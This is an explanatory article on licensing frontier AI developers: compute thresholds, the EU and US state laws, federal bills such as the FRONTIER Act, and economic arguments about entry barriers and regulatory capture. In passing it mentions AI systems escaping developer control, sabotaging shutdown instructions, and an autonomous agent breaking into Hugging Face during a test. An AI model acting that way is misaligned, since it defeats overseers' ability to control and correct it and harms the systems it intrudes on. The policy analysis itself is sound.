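# Does licensing frontier AI entrench leading companies and concentrate power?

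## Licences, registration, approval and compute thresholds explained

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, and a frontier developer is an organisation that trains them. Since 2023, legislators, researchers and some developers have proposed requiring official permission to train or release such a model, much as it is required to open a bank or sell a new drug. The aim is to prevent catastrophes, such as someone using a model to make a biological weapon. But an authority that decides which models are safe enough to train or release also decides, in practice, who can build them. Critics expect such rules to protect incumbents (companies already established in a market when a rule takes effect) or to give the state control of the technology. Defenders answer that a few developers are easier to watch than hundreds, and that spreading dangerous capabilities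 is also risky.

### The proposals of 2023

The idea reached a wide public on 16 May 2023, when Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, testified before a US Senate subcommittee. The Washington Times (2023) quoted him suggesting "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for the development and release of models above a threshold of capabilities. According to Tech Policy Press' *Transcript* of the hearing, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman what he would do if the decision were his, and Altman made three proposals. He would create an agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities and can revoke the licence. He would write safety standards with specific tests, such as whether a model can copy itself and escape onto other machines. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

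The main objections came up the same morning. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher who supported a new agency and safety reviews like those for medicines, warned of rules that impose "so much burden that only the big players can do it". Altman had just made nearly the same point, saying that the pressure should fall on leaders such as OpenAI and Google, leaving start-ups and open-source projects room to work. Christina Montgomery of IBM preferred to regulate particular uses of AI through existing agencies. Senator Josh Hawley thought the companies would end up controlling any agency, and suggested letting injured people sue instead. Altman's emphasis later shifted. Fortune (2025) reported that at a Senate hearing in May 2025 he asked for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

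In *Frontier AI Regulation* (July 2023), Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues proposed official safety standards, a duty for developers to register and report, and ways to enforce compliance, the strictest of which was licensing. The group came from universities, policy institutes, and OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, three companies with an obvious stake in the result. They did not recommend licensing the models that existed then. They thought a licence made sense only for the highest-risk activities, where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and milder rules looked inadequate.

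### From disclosure to prohibition

People often call all of these schemes "licensing", but they differ in who has to act first, who has to prove something, and what happens if the authority does nothing.

| Instrument | Who acts first | Who has to prove what | If the authority does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | The developer publishes or files information about its models and safety practices | The developer answers only for the truth of what it discloses | Release goes ahead |
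| Registration | The developer notifies the authority of an activity, such as a training run | The authority needs grounds to object | The activity goes ahead |
| Audit | An official or outside auditor checks the developer against a standard | The auditor has to find a breach, though the developer must open its records | The model stays in use |
| Approval regulation | The developer submits each model for review before further training, release or use | The developer has to show that this model is safe enough | The model stays on the shelf |
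| Licensing of the developer | The organisation applies before it starts work | The applicant has to show that it is fit to do the work | The organisation may not start |
| Prohibition | The legislature bans the activity | Anyone who wants to do it must get the law changed | The ban stands |

The important distinction is between audit and approval, because a company that needs approval must wait for the agency to act. An understaffed agency lets nearly everything through under registration but delays nearly everything under licensing. That delay probably hurts a newcomer living on investors' money more than a company already selling products. A legislature can reduce the problem by treating the agency's silence past a deadline as approval, which makes licensing work much like registration.

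Licensing in the general sense is any rule that makes an activity unlawful until an authority permits it, so approval of each model is a licence attached to a product. Anderljung and colleagues note that an authority could license either the activity or the entity that carries it out. The order of those two rows in the table is therefore debatable. A licence for the whole organisation may be the lighter burden for a company that already has one, if it can then release several models without a new review. It is the heavier burden for a company that still needs one, because the company must get permission before it has any model to show. This is a barrier to entry, meaning a cost or rule that a newcomer must overcome to compete with incumbents.

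Regulators can also require licences at different stages of AI development. *Licensing Frontier AI Development* (Smith, 2024) distinguishes between computing hardware, training and deployment. In Smith's example, Microsoft would need a licence for the data centre, and OpenAI would need one licence to train a model there and another to offer it to customers. Alternatively, a regulator could require a licence only for release, but refuse it to any developer that had trained the model carelessly. Smith would make licences conditional on security against theft, tests during and after training, and monitoring once the model is in use.

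Drug companies need approval to sell their products, which resembles a deployment licence. Requiring permission at the development stage is rarer, but Anderljung and colleagues give two examples. Experimental aircraft need a special certificate before anyone may test them, and US laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens must register and submit to inspection.

In a variant of audit that later proposals rely on, the government licenses private bodies, called independent verification organisations, to assess developers' safety measures. The legislature decides whether the developers also need official permission.

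### Why act before release

Most product law applies only after somebody has been hurt. The argument for acting earlier depends on two premises: that some of the harm would be irreversible, and that nobody can count on foreseeing it.

The first rests mostly on how easily a model spreads. Training a leading model cost tens of millions of dollars in 2023, but running one costs far less, so many more people can misuse a model than can make one. A developer also cannot recall an open-weight model, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download, run and modify. Even a restricted release can leak. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for access to the parameters of its model LLaMA. Within a week, according to Anderljung and colleagues, users had posted them on several websites. A model can also be stolen before any release, which is the main reason Anderljung and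 colleagues consider a licence to develop as well as a licence to deploy.

The second premise is more contested. As developers add computation and data, a model's overall error falls smoothly, but particular skills can appear suddenly. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung and colleagues give examples including modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Sceptics argue that these jumps result from how skills are measured, since steady improvement will look sudden on a test that gives credit only for exactly right answers. Anderljung and colleagues reply that the all-or-nothing measure is often the one that matters, as with whether a self-driving car crashes, and that nobody knows beforehand which gradual measure would have given warning. This reply seems right for a regulator's purposes, because a gradual measure found only afterwards doesn't help in deciding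 whether to allow the next training run.

Capabilities also grow after release. Users discovered that telling a model to reason step by step improved its answers, and developers can connect an old model to new tools. If tests miss dangers, there is more reason for caution before release, but less reason to think that an official review would find them. Smith, who favours licensing, conceded in 2024 that the science of evaluating AI was in its infancy. An authority that demands proof of safety when nobody knows how to supply it might refuse everyone, or settle for the kind of paperwork that large companies are best at producing.

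### How a compute threshold works

A rule that applies before training has to identify the models it covers before they exist. It usually does this with a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which duties apply. Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single step of arithmetic such as one multiplication or addition. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" above 10²⁵ FLOP. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, required reports to the government for models above 10²⁶ FLOP.

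A developer can estimate the figure on the back of an envelope. For language models of the usual design, the standard approximation is

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where a token is a word or a piece of one. The six comes from the way training works. For every token, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition while the model makes its prediction, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards costs about twice as much again: two operations plus four. (In models that use only some of their parameters for each token, only those count.)

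Training a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³), or 3.6 × 10²⁵, FLOP. This is well over the European threshold and about a third of the former American threshold of 10²⁶. To reach 10²⁶ on the same text, the model would need about 1.1 trillion parameters.

Training compute can also be estimated from chip use. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, an AI chip, performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP if it runs for a week at its rated speed. Training the model above would therefore take 10,000 of these chips about 19 weeks, and longer in practice because chips rarely reach that speed. A cloud company that rents out the chips could compare their use with what the developer reports.

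The possibility of outside checking is one of Heim and Koessler's reasons for using compute. The others are that compute roughly tracks capability, that a developer can calculate it before training starts, and that the threshold is hard to dodge, because a developer who cuts compute to stay under it will generally get a weaker model. Compute is also expensive. Anderljung and colleagues put the price of 10²⁶ FLOP at around $100 million or more in 2023, for the computation alone. A developer who can spend that much can presumably afford to meet some administrative requirements, so a high compute threshold in effect exempts small developers.

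How long the exemption lasts depends on how the threshold changes. The compute used to train leading models has grown about fourfold a year, or tenfold in roughly 20 months, and chips are getting cheaper. If the threshold stays fixed, smaller and smaller organisations will cross it, which Heim and Koessler count as a reason to raise it. But better algorithms mean that a model of a given capability needs less compute every year, which they count as a reason to lower it. Anderljung and colleagues suggest a formula that would lower the threshold automatically as efficiency improves. This would track the danger more closely but cover smaller developers sooner, a trade-off that any threshold involves.

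Compute is also easier to verify in principle than it has been in practice. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), EU, US and UK rules all relied on figures that developers reported themselves, with no independent technical check. A developer might also avoid a threshold by splitting a training run across reporting boundaries, or by distillation (training a small model on the outputs of a large one).

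Regulators also have to decide which computation counts towards a threshold. Heim and Koessler would count only the main training run, because the fine-tuning that follows usually added about 1 per cent to the total, and at most about 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of. The preamble to the EU Act suggests counting fine-tuning as well. The case for excluding the later stages has weakened since 2024, because developers have put far more computation into them.

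For these reasons, Heim and Koessler want compute to serve only as a first filter. In such a licensing scheme, the FLOP count would determine which developers have to apply for a licence, and the decision to grant it would depend on evaluations of the model.

### Thresholds of capability, spending and revenue

Altman told the Senate that a compute threshold would be the easiest to write but that he would prefer one based on capability. Pressed for examples, he suggested models that can manipulate people's behaviour or beliefs, and models that could help create novel biological agents. A capability threshold targets the danger directly, but nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so it suits permission to release much better than permission to train.

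A spending threshold, such as a dollar amount per training run, at first works much like a compute threshold. As chips get cheaper, the same sum buys more FLOP, so small developers stay exempt for longer, but increasingly capable models also fall below the threshold. It can also lead to disputes over whether to count costs such as salaries or failed experiments.

A revenue threshold protects start-ups better than any of the other tests, because most start-ups earn little. But revenue gives a regulator very little information about the model. The threshold would exempt a laboratory that had raised billions from investors but had nothing on sale yet, and on its own it would cover a supermarket chain that trained a harmless model to predict demand. Revenue therefore makes more sense as a second condition alongside compute than as a substitute for it.

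### Two kinds of concentration

*Frontier AI Regulation* lists ways the scheme could go wrong, and three of them concern power. First, licences could centralise power in the companies that hold them, so the paper suggests powers to address abuse of market dominance. Second, governments could abuse the authority to decide who builds AI, whether for narrow political interests or under a corrupt or authoritarian regime. For this the paper suggests institutional checks and balances. Third, a regulator or its rules could be steered towards the interests of the industry it regulates, which is called regulatory capture. The paper considers this a continuing risk because so much of the expertise is inside the companies. Its suggested remedies include independent experts and a waiting period before officials may work for the companies they supervised.

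Much of the later dispute uses the phrase "concentration of power" for at least two different worries without distinguishing them. Market concentration is the share of an industry's sales, capability or inputs that its few largest firms hold. Political power concentration means that a small group makes decisions that bind everyone, and others cannot check that group's power.

Market concentration and concentrated political power can each exist without much of the other. Suppose that twenty companies of similar size train frontier models, and one minister can cancel any of their licences without giving reasons. The market is competitive, but the minister has a great deal of political power. Or suppose that two companies sell nearly all frontier AI, but courts, legislators and a free press can still restrain both. Customers may pay too much and have little choice, yet neither company can make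 rules for everyone else. The two problems need different remedies, because antitrust law does not limit the minister's power and judicial review of licensing decisions would not add a third seller.

The two can also reinforce each other, which is partly why people confuse them. At the 2023 hearing Senator Cory Booker said it was terrifying how few companies "control and affect the lives of so many of us", and asked whether concentration in AI worried the witnesses. Altman answered in terms of the number of suppliers. He expected few companies at the leading edge and saw "benefits and danger" in that, since the authorities would have fewer developers to watch, but enough had to remain to give consumers a choice. Marcus was concerned about political influence. He feared "technocracy combined with oligarchy", in which a few companies shape what people believe through systems whose training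 data outsiders cannot inspect. More suppliers would meet Altman's condition but would not by themselves open that data to inspection.

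## Frontier AI rules in force and proposed at the end of 2026

At the end of 2026, no law in force in the European Union or the United States makes a frontier developer get permission before it trains or releases a model. The existing laws make developers publish information, report accidents and in some cases register, and the European Commission can also intervene once a model is out. A duty to wait for an official's decision appears only in bills that Congress has not passed, and neither of the two best-known bills, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, contains one. (China runs a registration system of its own, and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary.)

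| Rule | Status | Whom it covers | Main duties | Permission needed before training or release? | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | In force; enforcement powers since August 2026 | All providers, with extra duties above 10²⁵ FLOP | Document the model; above the threshold, notify, test, reduce risks and report incidents | No | 3 per cent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
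| California SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, with extra duties above $500 million yearly revenue | Publish reports and a safety framework; report incidents | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect 1 January 2027 | Much the same developers as in California | Publish a framework; report incidents within 72 hours; register | No | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations |
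| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | In House committee | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP, in three tiers | Publish reports; higher tiers also register, undergo audits and hire a licensed assessor | No, though larger developers must register first | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | In House committee | Sellers of AI services above $100 million of compute and $500 million of revenue | Keep the ability to shut the system down; report incidents | No | $2 million a day; $20 million for defying an order |
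| AI Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | In Senate committee | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP | Take part in federal testing | Before release, on one reading of the bill | At least $1 million a day |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493, H.R. 10538) | In committee in both houses | "Superintelligent" systems; for the pause, systems above 10²⁵ FLOP | Stop development | Banned outright, or paused until a regulator is ready | 20 years in prison |

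### The laws already passed

The EU AI Act gives its regulator the most power of the laws in force. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. The company can argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size. Unless that argument succeeds, it must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, guard against theft and report serious incidents. It can release the model without waiting for an answer. But since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand information, order changes and, if those are not enough, restrict a model or take it off the market. This is registration backed by a strong power to object, which the Commission needs grounds to use.

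California's SB 53 is mainly a disclosure law. Any developer that trains a model using more than 10²⁶ FLOP must publish a report with each new model. Those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue must also publish a framework explaining how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. No state official has to approve the framework, but the attorney general can seek a penalty if the company doesn't follow it. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency office, usually within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act is similar but sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and creates a register of large developers. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* (2026).

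Illinois has a similar statute, SB 315. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) of the FRONTIER Act, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, groups SB 315 with the California and New York laws as "frontier-safety" statutes in a passage about rules on disclosure, outside audits and incident reports.

California has also legislated on who may vouch for an AI developer's safety. SB 813 deals with private verification organisations, and AB 1405 deals with the enrolment of AI auditors. Neither requires developers to get a licence.

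### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, began with a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. They split it into separate bills because a single bill would have had to pass through as many as eight House committees, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). The safety provisions became the FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026.

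The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) after the original run, so a developer cannot stay under the threshold by moving computation to those stages. The two higher tiers depend on money, counted over the previous 36 months and including affiliated companies.

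| Tier | Financial test | Duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | None | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; report, usually every three months, on risks from models used inside the company |
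| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Hire a licensed verification organisation, which reports at least every six months |

The registration duty looks most like a licence. A large developer "may not develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model until it has filed a disclosure statement and paid a fee. But the statement lists only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and the bill does not let officials reject a company they consider unfit. A developer that fails to file owes $10,000 a day, which is trivial for a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI.

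Officials can raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but they cannot lower them. The bill requires them to consider better algorithms when they review the figures every two years, but better algorithms are a reason to lower the compute threshold, which they cannot do. If a dangerous model turned out to need only 5 × 10²⁵ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it. The ban on lowering thresholds protects small developers from gradually expanding regulation, but it also reduces safety somewhat.

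### Licences for the assessors

The FRONTIER Act creates a licence for assessors, which it calls independent verification organisations. Nobody may act as one without permission from a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An applicant submits a plan describing its tests, its staff's technical qualifications and its method for prescribing corrections. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate.

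The assessor then judges whether the developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh the remaining risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in one incident. The incident must also fall into a listed category, such as the model helping with a biological weapon or escaping the developer's control. Benefits and risks are hard to weigh precisely, and two competent assessors could easily disagree.

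If the assessor recommends corrections, the developer has 14 days to describe its response, and the assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is adequate. An unfavourable opinion does not by itself stop a release. The fines in this part of the bill are for failing to hire an assessor, withholding records, skipping reports or misleading the government. The scheme as introduced is an audit, but the Under Secretary must also write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action", and a strict rule could bring it closer to approval regulation.

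The assessors probably have an incentive to be cautious. An assessor loses its licence if a model it verified turns out to be inadequately protected, unless it had spotted the weakness and recommended a sufficient fix. It therefore has good reason to report every weakness it finds, and perhaps some that barely matter. It is immune from lawsuits over catastrophes, except where its wilful misconduct causes death or serious injury.

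A shortage of assessors could be a bigger problem. The duty to hire one begins a year after the Under Secretary first licenses an organisation with room for a client, so it doesn't begin if no organisation qualifies. But a single licensed assessor triggers the duty for every very large developer, and the bill has no provision for a company that finds the assessors fully booked. It does require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on the number of assessors, their capacity, their independence and any barriers to entry. The sponsors evidently thought the market for assessors might itself become concentrated.

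### Emergency orders and state law

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend the training, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". This power would apply to all three tiers, including small developers that are exempt from audits.

A provisional order can take effect without warning and lasts for up to 45 days. To go further, the Secretary must make a written finding and issue a final order, which expires after 90 days unless the Secretary makes a new finding. The developer can ask for a hearing, where the Secretary must show that the evidence supports the order. No court may review a provisional order until a final one follows, except on constitutional grounds, so a provisional order that lapsed after 45 days might never come before a judge. Wilfully defying an order carries up to ten years in prison.

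This differs from a licence because the government has to act first and give reasons. If the Commerce Department does nothing, the developer carries on. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

As introduced, the bill would also bar states from putting new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning outside auditing, incident reports, or disclosure about catastrophic risk. The auditing clause covers any requirement related to catastrophic risk that a developer get "certification, attestation, registration, accreditation, or other approval" in connection with training or release, so a state could not license frontier developers on safety grounds.

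The Senate had already rejected a much broader attempt to stop state regulation in July 2025, when it voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November 2026 she released an outline under which federal law would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). A state licensing law might survive under that version, though someone would have to decide whether it was "more protective" than the federal rules.

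*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), citing Politico, adds that her version would expand incident reporting. It would also give developers disclosure and audit duties covering recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to create its own successors while people do little of the work. Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. No new bill text had appeared by 26 November, so the July version is still the text to check claims against.

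### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have proposed a narrower bill in the U.S. House of Representatives. Their *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require some AI companies to be able to stop a system running, cut off users and shut the system down completely. The companies would also have to report serious incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days.

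The bill covers a system if the computing power used to develop it would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. To be covered, the company must also offer the technology to others through a programming interface, a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The department would update these definitions by rule every year, so the limits could change.

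After an incident, the department could order a shutdown or a milder measure. Qualifying incidents include cases where unintended conduct kills at least ten people or does $100 million of economic damage, where a system sabotages a shutdown instruction, or where it pursues a goal nobody intended. The company could ask for reconsideration but would have to obey in the meantime. If the department did not answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The company could then go to the federal appeals court in Washington. These provisions would not require a company to seek permission beforehand.

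The bill might not have covered the July 2026 incident that made it famous, in which an autonomous agent built on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform. Broadband Breakfast points out that the bill excludes incidents during structured testing and covers systems offered to third parties, whereas the breach began inside a structured test and involved an unreleased model.

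### Three invented developers

Three companies that had each trained one model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations would all be frontier developers under the FRONTIER Act, whatever they earn.

A company with $60 billion of yearly revenue easily passes the FRONTIER Act's $5 billion revenue test, but it is in the top tier only if it has also spent at least $10 billion on AI development in 36 months. A leading AI company of that size would almost certainly have done so. A supermarket chain with the same revenue and $2 billion of AI spending would be in the middle tier and would not need a licensed assessor. The Kill Switch Act counts only revenue from the AI system, not the company's other sales. The AI company is covered if it sold access to a system above the $100 million threshold and took in at least $500 million from it last year. The supermarket chain is not covered if it used its model only to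 manage its own stock.

The start-up spent $150 million on its training run, at cloud prices, and has no revenue. It falls outside the FRONTIER Act's top tier, and the Kill Switch Act does not cover it. It would have to publish a report when it released the model, report critical incidents and obey any emergency order, but it would not have to register or hire an auditor. These exemptions depend more on revenue than on size. Even if the start-up raised $12 billion from investors and spent it all on AI before selling anything, it would be in the lowest tier, because each higher tier requires both revenue and spending.

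The open-weight lab also spent $150 million on training, and its model earned $600 million last year. Three years at that rate would bring in $1.8 billion, far short of the FRONTIER Act's top tier. The lab would be in the middle tier if its total AI spending over 36 months reached $1 billion, but the training run alone does not show that it did.

Whether the Kill Switch Act covers the lab depends on how it distributes the model. If the lab runs the model for paying customers on its own servers, it meets all the tests. If it only lets people download the parameters and earns its money from technical support, it is probably outside the bill, although the words "other similar mechanism" make this arguable. Either way, a shutdown order would have limited effect, because the lab could switch off its own service but not the copies on other people's machines.

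California's SB 53 already treats the same lab as a large developer, because its revenue is above $500 million a year, and requires it to publish a safety framework. The FRONTIER Act would require a framework only if the lab had also spent $1 billion on AI. If federal law pre-empted SB 53 and the lab had spent less than that, it would have fewer duties.

Neither bill would stop any of the three from training or releasing a model unless an official issued an order against it. The FRONTIER Act would also give a company that grows into a higher tier at least 90 days to meet the new duties. As written, both bills mostly burden companies that are already large.

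### Bills that would require permission or ban development

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, a U.S. Senate bill introduced by Republican Josh Hawley and Democrat Richard Blumenthal, is harder to classify. It would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the bill covers systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and would require the programme to start within 90 days of enactment.

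Accounts of the bill differ on whether developers would need approval to deploy a model or would only have to disclose information about it first. Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025) describes a ban on deployment until a model meets the bill's safety criteria, which would be approval regulation. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), from a research institute that favours strong limits on AI, describes a duty to disclose. The disclosure reading looks better, because Nextgov's summary line also says that developers must participate before their models enter commerce, and a developer can take part in a test without having to pass it. The distinction could weaken in practice, because a department that controlled when tests took place could delay a release without refusing it.

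*AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reports that the two senators were pressing congressional leaders in September 2026 for a vote on "their AI bill". This was probably S. 2938, their joint bill on advanced systems, but it could be the bill about chatbots and children that they have also worked on together.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposed by Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, goes well beyond licensing. It would ban anyone from developing or deploying a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or one that is capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced development would pause until a new federal body had clear rules and a process for reviewing models. If that body then had to clear each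 model, approval regulation would replace the pause.

The pause would apply above 10²⁵ operations, according to Landes in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. This is a tenth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier, at about 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations, falls between the two thresholds, so its developer would have to stop under this bill but would not count as a frontier developer under the FRONTIER Act.

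The definition of superintelligence is also unclear. *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey of the bills by the law firm Crowell & Moring, lists criteria that the sponsors' short summary omits, including the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. The Hugging Face breach suggests that some AI systems could do the second by mid-2026. If meeting any one criterion were enough, the permanent ban might cover models that already exist.

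Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, was planning a bill that Crowell & Moring expected to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards were in place. The bill would also punish company employees who deploy "unauthorized" systems, which implies that systems would need approval before deployment. Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed a charter for AI companies.

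Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, proposed the Stop Rogue AI Act. It would ask the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards body, to write guidelines for organisations on tracking AI agents and monitoring what they do, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill would not create a mandatory government review of models.

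### Prospects after the November elections

In November 2026 the Democrats won both houses of Congress, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, by Lau and colleagues' count. They take control in January 2027, when any bill the old Congress has not passed expires and must be reintroduced.

The FRONTIER Act had 11 co-sponsors from both parties in mid-November, according to Crowell & Moring. Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and a floor vote in December on a combined package. That timetable looks doubtful after Trahan's rewrite, because the two sponsors no longer agree on state law. House Democrats elected Lieu to their fourth-ranking post on 18 November. He wanted to pass the Kill Switch Act before the old Congress ended, but it was still in the Homeland Security Committee at the end of November. He was also drafting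 a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states go further.

The new majorities are too small to legislate alone. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, and overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if everyone votes. In September, President Trump dismissed the AI companies' calls for a slowdown, and WLRN quotes him calling the claim that AI will take over and destroy the world a "hoax". Audits, incident reports and shutdown powers already have sponsors from both parties, so they have a better chance of becoming law than a developer licence or a ban.

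## The argument that licensing protects leading companies

Critics of licensing expect it to protect the companies that already build frontier AI, even if nobody involved is corrupt or intends that result. A rule can make the public safer and still be much easier for a large company to comply with than for a small one. Critics make a milder version of this argument against registration and audits, so it also applies to the FRONTIER Act and the state laws.

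### Why a company might want regulation

The theory goes back to 1971, when the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves, and that it is "designed and operated primarily" to benefit them. He reasoned that a powerful industry would seek rules instead of cash because subsidies attract newcomers who take a share, whereas control over entry keeps the gains for existing firms. He therefore expected every industry with enough political power to try to control entry. He also expected industries to try to suppress substitutes, as butter producers did with margarine. For a company that sells access to its AI model, the obvious substitute is an open-weight model that customers can run themselves.

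Readers now associate the article with regulatory capture, although Stigler never used the phrase there, as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. His famous sentence is too strong. A fiftieth-anniversary essay in ProMarket puts it first among the article's weaknesses, and Stigler himself allowed for exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes a more modest version by the economist Sam Peltzman, in which rules that are good for health or safety on balance can still harm competition because large firms cope better with the cost. Critics of AI licensing need only this version, which is easier to believe.

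A rule can increase a leading company's profits even when it raises that company's costs. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models an industry with one dominant firm and many small rivals that follow its price. If a rule raises the rivals' production costs, they supply less and the dominant firm can charge more. The dominant firm gains whenever the price it can get for its current output rises by more than its own average cost.

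Suppose the leader has half the market, and a price rise of 1 per cent makes customers buy 1 per cent less and small rivals offer 1 per cent more. In this model, a rule that adds $3 to the rivals' cost of producing one more unit lets the leader raise its price by $1 without losing any sales. The leader profits if the rule costs it less than $1 a unit. It doesn't have to drive rivals out of business or, as in a price war, sell at a loss first.

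Salop and Scheffman list product standards and government regulation among the ways a company can raise its rivals' costs. They add that even a cost increase shared equally by all companies can raise the industry's profits, if newcomers can't easily enter and customers have no good alternative. So an AI company that offers to bear the cost of a rule isn't necessarily acting against its own interest.

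Much of the cost of getting a licence is fixed, so it is about the same for a company with a thousand customers as for one with a hundred million. Some other costs of AI regulation, such as monitoring users' requests for signs of misuse, grow with sales. Hviid and Olczak note in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the early theory concentrated on variable costs. A fixed cost affects competition mainly by changing how many firms find it worthwhile to enter the market.

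### What a fixed cost does to entry

A standard way to estimate this effect is the Cournot model, in which each firm chooses how much to produce, taking the others' output as given. Suppose that n identical firms sell the same product, that the price is a − Q when they produce Q units in total, and that each unit costs c to make. Each firm then does best by producing (a − c)/(n + 1) units. The price exceeds c by the same amount, (a − c)/(n + 1), so each firm's profit before fixed costs is

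[(a − c)/(n + 1)]².

If anyone may enter by paying a fixed cost F, new firms keep arriving until this profit has fallen to F. Setting the two equal and rearranging gives

n + 1 = (a − c)/√F.

So n + 1 is proportional to 1/√F, and a fourfold increase in fixed cost cuts n + 1 in half.

The table applies this to three separate industries that each start with nine firms. The compliance cost of $20 million is an invented figure.

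| Fixed cost before the rule | Fixed cost after the rule | Change in n + 1 | Firms the market can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $1.02 billion | Down about 1% | 8.9 |
| $100 million | $120 million | Down about 9% | 8.1 |
| $5 million | $25 million | Down about 55% | 3.5 |

The number of firms in an industry must be a whole number. The textbook chapter *Cournot Industry Performance* explains that it is the largest number at which every firm covers its fixed cost. All nine firms in the first industry would therefore usually survive. One would leave only if all nine had been within about 2 per cent of failing to cover their fixed costs, and the chance of that is roughly one in nine if every possible starting position is equally likely. In the last industry only three firms would remain, and the margin between price and unit cost would more than double.

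The effect of a licence on competition depends mostly on where the legislature puts the threshold, because $20 million is a minor expense in some industries and ruinous in others. Training a model with 10²⁶ FLOP cost around $100 million in 2023, which is the middle row of the table. The FRONTIER Act requires a licensed assessor only above $10 billion of AI spending, where $20 million would add 0.2 per cent. But if a compute threshold stays fixed while chips get cheaper, $20 million will gradually become a larger share of costs for the developers just above it.

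The natural reply to the fixed-cost argument is therefore to exempt small firms. Stigler's theory suggests that legislatures will want to, because small firms have more political influence than their market share would imply. When the US government handed out quotas for imported oil, the smallest refiners got 11.4 per cent of their daily needs and the largest got 3.8 per cent. However, those small refiners already existed and could lobby, which a company that hasn't been founded yet can't do.

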